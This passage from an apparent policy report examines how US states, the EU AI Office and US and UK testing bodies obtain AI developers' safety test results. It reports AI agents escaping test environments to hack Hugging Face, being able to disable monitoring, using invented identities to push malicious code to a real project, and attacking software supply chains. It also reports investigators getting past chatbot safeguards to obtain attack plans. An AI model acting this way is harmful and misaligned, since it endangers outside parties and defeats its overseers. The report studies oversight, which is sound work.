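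The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* identifies grounds for a dispute over the subpoena's scope. The requests about other incidents and for the names of people who raised concerns have no date limits, and none of the 16 requests mentions Alabama consumers, although the state issued the subpoena under a consumer protection law. The subpoena also sets out no penalty for failing to comply. On 16 September, two days after the deadline, Katherine Robertson, the official leading the investigation, said that Alabama "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*).

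### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. The department also asked anyone with information to come forward.

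On 16 November Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The suit makes two claims, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). California alleges under its Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let its models enter other organisations' systems without permission. California also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. It wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from any misconduct, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

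If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single serious violation. California might argue for a much larger count, such as one violation for every customer OpenAI misled. Whatever the count, an order to change how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports California's statement that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, so the inquiry seems to have produced new information. But Bonta's office says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents. Without those details, the total does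 not separate harmless lapses from break-ins, and nobody has confirmed that every incident was a cyberattack.

The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. It alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders that described selected incidents only in general terms (quoted in The Vanguard USA, 2026).

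OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed Bonta's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face, according to Myrow (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. OpenAI also points out that it published both a detailed technical report and an independent report it had commissioned, and notified the organisations affected. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research released their own report alongside OpenAI's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, and that it also omits the reasoning of OpenAI's employees.

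Both sides' accounts of what OpenAI provided could be accurate, because a company can publish a long report and brief officials repeatedly while withholding the internal records behind the report. The reports give the public far more information about a failed test than most developers have disclosed. But to find out what OpenAI left out, or what its employees thought at the time, a regulator needs the internal records rather than redacted messages to outsiders.

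### What compulsion adds

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, disclosed a serious early warning of the kind investigators look for. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, models under test had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed. This was weeks before the attack, and the public learned of it three months after the team did. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

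OpenAI disclosed the May warning in its own report, six days after Alabama subpoenaed all of the company's records on the test. It might have done so without the subpoena, but if it had left the warning out, investigators could have found it in those records, and the omission would have looked deliberate.

A developer deciding whether to hide a result has to consider this risk from the start. Suppose its model has a 10% chance of causing an incident that outsiders notice, and investigators would then have an 80% chance of finding the hidden result. The chance of discovery is 8%. If the developer would lose 250 points on discovery, its expected loss from hiding the result is 20 points. This equals the expected fine in the earlier example, which did not deter the developers with the worst results. Here the expected loss is higher for those developers, because more dangerous models are more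 likely to cause an incident.

A developer that doesn't test its models has no hidden results for investigators to find, so not testing could be legally safer. California's case reduces that advantage because it accuses OpenAI of inadequate safeguards and monitoring as well as misleading statements. A developer that failed to look for danger could also be accused of inadequate safeguards and monitoring. But the state also relies on what OpenAI knew. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. That would be harder to argue about a company that had never measured its models' hacking ability. If the court treats such knowledge as essential, developers will have more reason not to test.

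### Why a subpoena comes late and may find little

When California sued, four months after the attack, it still did not have the records it wanted. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so even a full answer about the July test would have come too late to inform a decision about the newer model. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford University, told Myrow that discovery in the lawsuit, in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, could provide a fuller account of what happened. But Myrow notes that a settlement before trial could prevent this. The US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation, which could take years.

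The investigations also depended on an incident that outsiders could see. Hugging Face detected the break-in and reported it to the FBI. The states say OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own models were responsible. A failed virus test might have no visible consequence until someone used the model to plan an attack. Until then, an attorney general would have little reason to issue a subpoena, and the test result could stay hidden for years.

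An office that demands records may get more than it can read. The states' letter cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's tests produce so much data that its employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Requesting "all documents" about such tests could make the important ones hard to find, but a narrow request might miss them.

Publishing bad news can also make a developer easier to sue. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could disable monitoring. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems had hacked into places they should not have. California could reply that OpenAI's models caused the best-known attack.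 Even so, a rival that reads the complaint may publish less about its own incidents.

A developer may also decide to write less down. Destroying records became risky for OpenAI once the states had asked it to preserve them, but a company that has received no such request has more freedom over what it keeps. Developers will probably go on storing scores and computer logs because they need them to improve their models. They can more easily do without a memo in which an employee explains that the results are alarming, and that memo would be the best evidence of who understood the danger.

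Alabama's subpoena counts telephone calls and conversations as communications, and it requires OpenAI to name the people who raised concerns even if nobody wrote the concerns down. But an employee who expects to be named to investigators may prefer to say nothing. The 15 states had asked OpenAI to ensure that no whistleblower suffered for speaking up. That might reassure employees who fear their employer, but not those who want to stay out of a lawsuit.

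## Model reports to the European Union's AI Office

State attorneys general asked for OpenAI's test records only after its models had attacked another company. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them whether or not anything has gone wrong. Several large developers have also signed a code of practice under which they report the results to the EU's AI Office when they release a model. The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive branch.

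### From the AI Act to the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires a developer to evaluate its model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". As part of this, the developer must attack the model to find its weaknesses and document the attempts. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

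Article 55 does not name any test or describe a report on the results. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies these details in its safety and security chapter, which independent experts drafted at the Commission's request. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a developer has complied with the Act. Arab 48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer that has not signed still has to test its models but does not have to report in the form the Code prescribes, so the AI Office may have to ask for the results.

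### What a Model Report contains

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report (Model Report). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code's text, sets out the rules. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must test the model, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model has not reached. The signatory may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

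The report must give "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks". It must also explain how the developer ran each test, what tasks it set, how it marked the answers and what it did to draw out the model's full abilities. For the virus test, the AI Office would learn how the model scored against trained biologists, if the developer had compared them. The report must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the developer draws out everything the model can do. A developer therefore can't report only on a version that refuses most questions, the practice STREAM warns about.

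For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen examples of prompts and the model's responses, so that the AI Office can check how the developer marked them. If the developer wrongly marked 5% of a model's responses as harmless, five examples would include at least one of those responses only 23% of the time, compared with 95% of the time for 60 examples. The AI Office can ask for more examples, but it relies on the developer to pick them at random.

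The developer must also justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it allowed for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. It must state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold. For example, a developer that relies on a filter to block questions about viruses might say that its justification fails once users can reliably get around the filter. The AI Office can then hold the developer to that statement when someone publishes a jailbreak.

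Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model as well. The developer has to explain why it chose them and attach any available reports, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluators. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

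The Code also sets deadlines:

| Event | What the AI Office should receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The developer approves or updates its safety framework | The full framework | Within five business days |
| The developer puts a new model on the market | The Model Report | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| The developer changes a released model in a way that undermines its case for safety | An updated report | The developer finishes it before releasing the change and sends it within five business days of approving it |
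| A serious incident, a near miss or a better test undermines that case | An updated report | Within a reasonable time |
| Nothing of this kind happens, but the model is among the developer's most capable | An updated report | At least every six months, with some exceptions |

The 15-day extension is available only if the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The interim report must give the developer's reasons for judging the risk acceptable, but it need not include the full test results. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office saw its virus score, about as long as the public waited for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card.

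The rule on changes would help in cases like Google's Deep Think update, where the public could not tell whether Google had tested the new version. The Code lists further training and using more computing power to generate answers as possible reasons for a new report. If either materially changes what a model can do, the developer must reassess the model before releasing the change in the EU.

### What a missing result tells the AI Office

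If a signatory's report on a new model contains no virus test result, the developer may have hidden a bad score or never run a test. Either way, it has broken the Code of Practice, because biological weapons are one of the four risks that every signatory must test for. Under California's law, the same omission is a breach only if the developer's own framework promises the test. Breaking the Code does not automatically break the AI Act, but a developer with no biological test at all would struggle to show that it had evaluated its model to the state of the art.

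The AI Office can easily notice that a whole kind of test is missing, but it would be much harder to notice that a developer ran the virus test four times and reported only the most reassuring run. The Code forbids this by requiring the report to include all relevant results. It also requires signatories to keep detailed records of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. But the developer initially decides which results are relevant, and it might dismiss the three worse runs as attempts to get the software working. The Code does not require a log that the developer cannot edit.

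The developer also chooses the test. The Code's examples range from sets of questions to human uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. A developer could give its model a list of virology questions when a trial with novices in a laboratory would reveal more. The AI Office could object only by arguing that the list fell short of the state of the art.

The Code limits this choice. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time, which for most tests means at least 20 business days. These requirements leave more room for weak tests than a fixed procedure would, but they can keep up with the technology. Unlike a bicycle maker under the American brake rule, a signatory must replace its test when the state of the art advances.

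A larger exemption applies to models that a developer considers "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on short tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. The new model then needs no outside evaluators, six-monthly updates or public summary. The earlier model can be one that reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. The developer must justify the comparison in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least see that it used the exemption.

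The duty to report every relevant result could discourage developers from running tests that the Code does not require, because they can avoid disclosing bad results by not running those tests. The Code partly counters this by requiring open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. A developer that finds an unacceptable risk can also add safeguards and reassess the model, so a bad first result need not block a release, and testing remains worthwhile if the safeguards cost little to add.

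A more serious gap concerns models that never reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. OpenAI had not released the model involved in the attack on Hugging Face. Zhang (2026) argues in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* that it is therefore unclear whether the Act's duties on testing and incident reporting applied to that model.

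The Code also calls for signatories to assess risks during development and to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. But if a developer gets an alarming result and decides not to release the model, it does not have to submit a Model Report. Withholding the model protects the public from a dangerous product, but the developer can keep using it internally. California would require a confidential summary of any assessment of that use.

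### Questions, inspections and fines

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives August 2027 as the date for models on the market before August 2025, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

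The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed them five days later. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients, although Virkkunen reportedly said they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

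In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, and Arab 48 stressed that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing. By early December, no Commission evaluation of a model or fine on its developer had become public.

A request for information is useful because the AI Office can fine a developer for an incomplete answer as well as for a false or misleading one. A ban only on lying would let a careful developer leave something out. For example, if the AI Office asks for every virus test on a model, a developer that sends only the two with favorable results has given an incomplete answer.

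If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how. The Commission can demand the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that determine its behaviour), its source code, and access as extensive as the developer gives its own employees. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the Commission did, so the developer cannot learn the test questions and train its model to pass. It may appoint independent experts, after checking their ties to AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. With these powers, the Commission can run a virus test that the developer skipped.

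In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if it has initial evidence of a violation and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that is €1.2 billion. If the AI Office discovered a hidden result one time in five, the expected fine would be at most €240 million, compared with at most $200,000 for a single violation in California.

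The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to about ten years in total. But it may seldom impose the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner proves compliance could hurt more than a fine.

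The AI Office also has a secure inbox for whistleblowers, where employees and contractors of model developers can anonymously send information and answer follow-up questions. An employee could report that the developer left out a bad result or skipped a test it was supposed to run. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for such a channel in July 2025. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain about that developer. The AI Office's general complaints form does not cover these duties and requires people to identify themselves.

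The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices, but kept the duty to evaluate advanced models. It also requires the Commission to publish an assessment of whether codes of practice are adequate.

The amendments gave the AI Office new powers over products, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model. For these products, officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve documents. An inspection of a chatbot might turn up test records for the model behind it. But American and Chinese developers do most of their research outside the EU, so inspectors may not be able to get those records.

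### A full report for the regulator and a summary for the public

The AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions, unless national security law requires them, and must keep business secrets confidential. The public may get nothing, because signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a summary with every new frontier model. If a signatory publishes no summary, an outsider cannot tell whether it thought one unnecessary, used the exemption for similar models or broke the Code. The AI Office may therefore be able to distinguish developers that failed tests from those that were not tested, while the public still cannot.

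There are good reasons to keep much of a Model Report confidential. Randomly chosen examples of how a model answers questions about viruses with its safeguards off could help someone make a weapon. The report also describes how the developer trained the model and plans to improve it over the next six months, which competitors would want to know. If developers had to publish all this, they would have a strong reason to write less of it down.

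Confidentiality also makes developers more willing to disclose their results. If developers lost only 2 points by reporting confidentially, instead of the 10 in the earlier example, all those scoring above 4 would disclose, not just those above 20. A duty to report changes this calculation, but a developer still gains less from hiding a result if the regulator won't share it with customers, rivals or people who might sue.

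However, outsiders have caught several of the problems described so far by comparing published documents. Anyone could see that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's own limit on lying, and the Midas Project noticed that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for GPT-6 Astra. The Code requires signatories to define tiers for loss of control, so OpenAI may have told the AI Office which one Astra reached. If so, the regulator has information that the Midas Project wanted published. Customers also cannot react to bad results that are kept from them.

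Confidential reporting depends heavily on the AI Office having enough experts to read the reports critically. In 2025, the drafting chairs doubted that it did. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes alongside the Code, they called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole, and complained that nobody there was assigned to follow frontier developments. They had written their chapter of the Code for about 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. The 2026 amendments provide for "adequate resources" for the AI Office, subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, but do not specify a sum.

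Outside researchers may make some results public. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the exemption for similar models applies. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and the evaluators' findings appear only once the model is in use.

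## Testing by governments before and after release

A government that tests a model itself depends less on what the developer reports. If officials test a model on the virus questions, they get a score whatever result the developer got, and even if the developer never ran the test. The European Commission can force developers to allow such testing, but the US and UK governments have done far more of it, mostly with developers' consent.

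### From required reports to voluntary tests

The United States first required disclosure through an executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. The order made AI developers report to the Commerce Department and, according to The Decoder, relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says developers had to report, among other things, who held a model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The rule initially applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold California later chose, and to models trained mainly on genetic sequences with more than 10²³ operations.

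The order required developers to report the results of tests they had run, but did not require them to run any. A developer that reported no virus result might have broken the rule by hiding one, or might have complied because it never tested. In the simple economic model, such a duty discourages testing. Kolt and colleagues expected required reports to have the opposite effect, because outside experts could check developers' claims and careless companies would then invest more in safety. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before it had been in force long enough to show which effect it would have.

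The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, a testing body created in 2023, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the center test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar agreements in 2024 and had since renegotiated them. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements.

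By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. It mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. NIST says developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part.

A developer can still decline, because the agreements are voluntary and no statute gives the center permanent standing.

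### Forty evaluations and few reports

The center has published little about these evaluations. NIST does list a 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but anyone can download and test that Chinese model without an agreement. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Representative Ro Khanna cites a joint evaluation by the center and its British counterpart of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The evaluators found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks (Khanna (2026)).

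In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a web page section about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction. Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross about the instruction in June (Budd (2026), in *CAISI Letter*), and Khanna asked for the reasons in August. In November the center was still not publishing, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

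Secrecy has some justification. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers, and a developer that expected the center to publish bad results might stop supplying models. But secrecy also makes the center's silence about a model as hard to interpret as a developer's. British officials can be just as reticent. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the UK institute had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on which models it tests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

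The center has also lost some of its independence. Its director, Collin Burns, held the job for four days in April 2026, reportedly because White House officials disliked Burns's past work at Anthropic. Burns's successor left within months. The center now has a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. AP describes the new reporting line as informal. Critics told AP that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the center more money.

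A second testing scheme now exists alongside the center's agreements. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. The government would see a model before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The White House completed the details in August, and the tests measure how well a model can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). As of 10 September, it had not published the details (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Because the threshold is classified, the public cannot tell whether a developer that skipped the tests had a qualifying model.

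### The UK institute loses early access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is larger than the American center and has £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AP puts the American center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's.

Anthropic used to give AISI unusually deep access. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that British researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with internal security information, and that Anthropic changed its safeguards because of what they found. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model for hacking at the time. AISI published its findings six days after Anthropic announced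 the model. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations without first giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, said that comparable American bodies had received access.

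AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI talked daily with developers, including Anthropic. The Cabinet Office pointed out that AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic said it was working to expand access to Mythos 5.1 but did not publicly explain why it had left AISI out.

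According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, British officials suspected that American companies were becoming protectionist in line with the Trump administration, which had temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models in June. This is one possible explanation, but Anthropic had let AISI test the previous version, Mythos 5, even while limiting that model to American organisations.

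An accident during testing might also help explain why UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1. In August AISI disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking exercise, an AI agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. Anthropic then paused some external hacking tests while it tightened security, according to Ticong, but nobody has confirmed that this is why AISI did not receive the model.

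Three weeks later, AISI reportedly lost early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *Politico* reported that Cairncross's office had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a senior US official who explained to *Politico* that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. The policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra, unless US agencies had tested that model first. Neither company replied to ITPro. AISI said it continued to work closely with both companies and the US government, and that no country could tackle these risks alone.

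### What a refusal reveals

A developer's refusal to let a government test its model is much weaker evidence that the model is dangerous if someone else may have caused the refusal. Inferring danger from a refusal uses the same reasoning as the unravelling argument.

Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and developers can choose whether to let governments test them. Suppose also that developers refuse access to 60% of the dangerous models and 20% of the safe ones, perhaps because some companies with safe models want to protect trade secrets. Out of 100 models, they refuse access to 30 dangerous ones and 10 safe ones, so a model has a 75% chance of being dangerous if its developer refuses access.

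Now suppose the US government blocks foreign access to 80% of models, whatever their test results, and developers decide freely about the rest. AISI is then refused 46 of the 50 dangerous models and 42 of the 50 safe ones. The chance that a refused model is dangerous falls to 52%, barely more than the 50% AISI would have assumed without asking, so a developer with a bad result can refuse without attracting much suspicion.

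If the government blocks only models above a threshold of hacking ability, blocking a model suggests that it is capable but does not show that its safeguards failed.

A developer that refused because of a government request could clear itself by publishing the request for others to check. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published such a request, but this is not strong evidence that none existed, because a company may have good reasons not to publish correspondence with the White House.

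A developer that refuses government testing may still have tested the model itself. Anthropic publicly reported that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in one simulation, an unflattering result even though the rate was down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. But AISI lost the chance to check that result and to recommend changes before launch.

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could require tests of any model sold in the United Kingdom, but it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer there. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

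UK AISI can still test models after release. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain in simulations.

### Tests without permission

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four public chatbots in spring 2026 without telling their developers. It chose ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok because surveys and web traffic showed they were widely used. According to MeriTalk (2026), the GAO randomly assigned two chatbots to a scenario about a bomb meant to kill many people and the other two to one about an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. Investigators posed as ordinary users and tested each chatbot once.

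All four chatbots showed some resistance, such as refusing requests, but investigators got past the safeguards and obtained usable information from each within 12 hours. They combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience to assemble attack plans, then checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts. GAO judged the plans largely viable but found mistakes, including inaccurate maps and an attack date that did not match any scheduled event, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

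GAO published the report on 18 November but did not disclose the prompts or which chatbot produced each result. The Chinese institute CAICT also withheld names when it rated 15 models, which protected developers because some models did better than others. Anonymity protects the four American developers much less, since every chatbot's safeguards failed.

The companies objected on several grounds:

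- Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had helped more than an ordinary internet search would have. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit.
- Anthropic also said that the tests captured a single moment, were too few for statistical significance and could not rank the chatbots. GAO agreed.
- OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. GAO pointed to its methodology and said that ChatGPT had in the end provided information someone could use in an attack.
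- OpenAI and Google said that GAO had tested older models. OpenAI put the requests behind 325 of the responses to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers, but OpenAI ran that check itself.
- SpaceXAI, which now operates Grok, said it had since improved every layer of its technology, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*.

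The first objection is the most serious. GAO had no group of investigators working without a chatbot, so its tests cannot show how much the chatbots added. The tests are better evidence about safeguards. One trial per chatbot cannot show how often the safeguards fail, but if each chatbot's safeguards had a 50% chance of lasting 12 hours, all four would have failed only one time in 16. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Kevin Walsh of GAO concluded that the companies are not fully in control of their products.

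A covert tester gets the same version as everyone else, and the developer cannot prepare for the test or refuse it. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after testing had ended. But GAO can test only products already on sale. It also published its results about half a year after the tests, and by then the companies had newer models. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) quotes OpenAI making this point about its GPT-6 models.

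### How far government tests replace developers' reports

| Tester | Does it need the developer's consent? | Which version does it test? | What does the public see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Yes, before release | The one the developer supplies, often with fewer safeguards | Almost nothing since June 2026 |
| UK institute | Yes, before release | The one the developer supplies, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Selected findings |
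| GAO | No | The public product, with its safeguards on | Findings that do not name the chatbot |

A government that tests a model for a particular danger can learn whether the model passes without having to guess what the developer's silence means. But it can do this only for the models it tests. In the earlier example, half of all developers have tested and silence is worth 41.4 points. If the government tests the models of one in five silent developers, chosen at random, a developer with a score of 20 can still expect about 37 points from staying silent and only 20 from publishing. Government tests would expose a fifth of the hidden results, but without a penalty they would not persuade anyone to stop hiding them.

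The timing of government tests also affects whether developers run their own. In the earlier example of repairs, a developer that gave up 5 points to run a test and could then fix a bad model averaged about 55. If the government tests every model before release and shares the score, the developer can skip its own test, repair the model after seeing the government's result, and average about 60. If the government tests only after release and judges the version it finds, a developer that has not tested averages 50, so it does better by testing first. Free government tests before release could therefore replace some private testing, while covert tests after release encourage it. The effect is probably small now because governments test few models and look for only some dangers.

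Governments can find only what their staff and time allow. The June order allows at most 30 days before release, while the EU's Code of Practice says most tests need at least 20 business days, or about four weeks. A developer that hands over its model a week before launch leaves too little time for a proper test. Some testing methods are also immature. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told AP that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act. For instance, a tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight will miss any serious mistakes it made along the way.

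Testers also have to trust that they received the right version. A developer might supply an early version and then train the model further. It might also report that a government institute checked the model without saying when, as Google did when it said the UK institute had checked Gemini 2.5. CAISI's agreements also allow it to test models after release, so it could ask the public version the same questions and look for differences. That would not help with a model the developer uses only internally.

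Testing a model does not show officials what its developer already knew. By 26 May 2026, OpenAI's staff had noticed that models under test had reached the open internet, but an official examining a finished model could easily have missed this. If CAISI finds that a model can help someone make a virus and the system card does not mention it, the developer may have hidden the same result or never run the test. In either case, officials know enough to demand better safeguards, but they would need the developer's test records to decide whether they can believe its other reports.

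## Outside evaluators and auditors inside AI companies

Since March 2026, a few outside researchers have worked inside AI companies, with access to internal systems and records that someone testing a finished model would not normally see.

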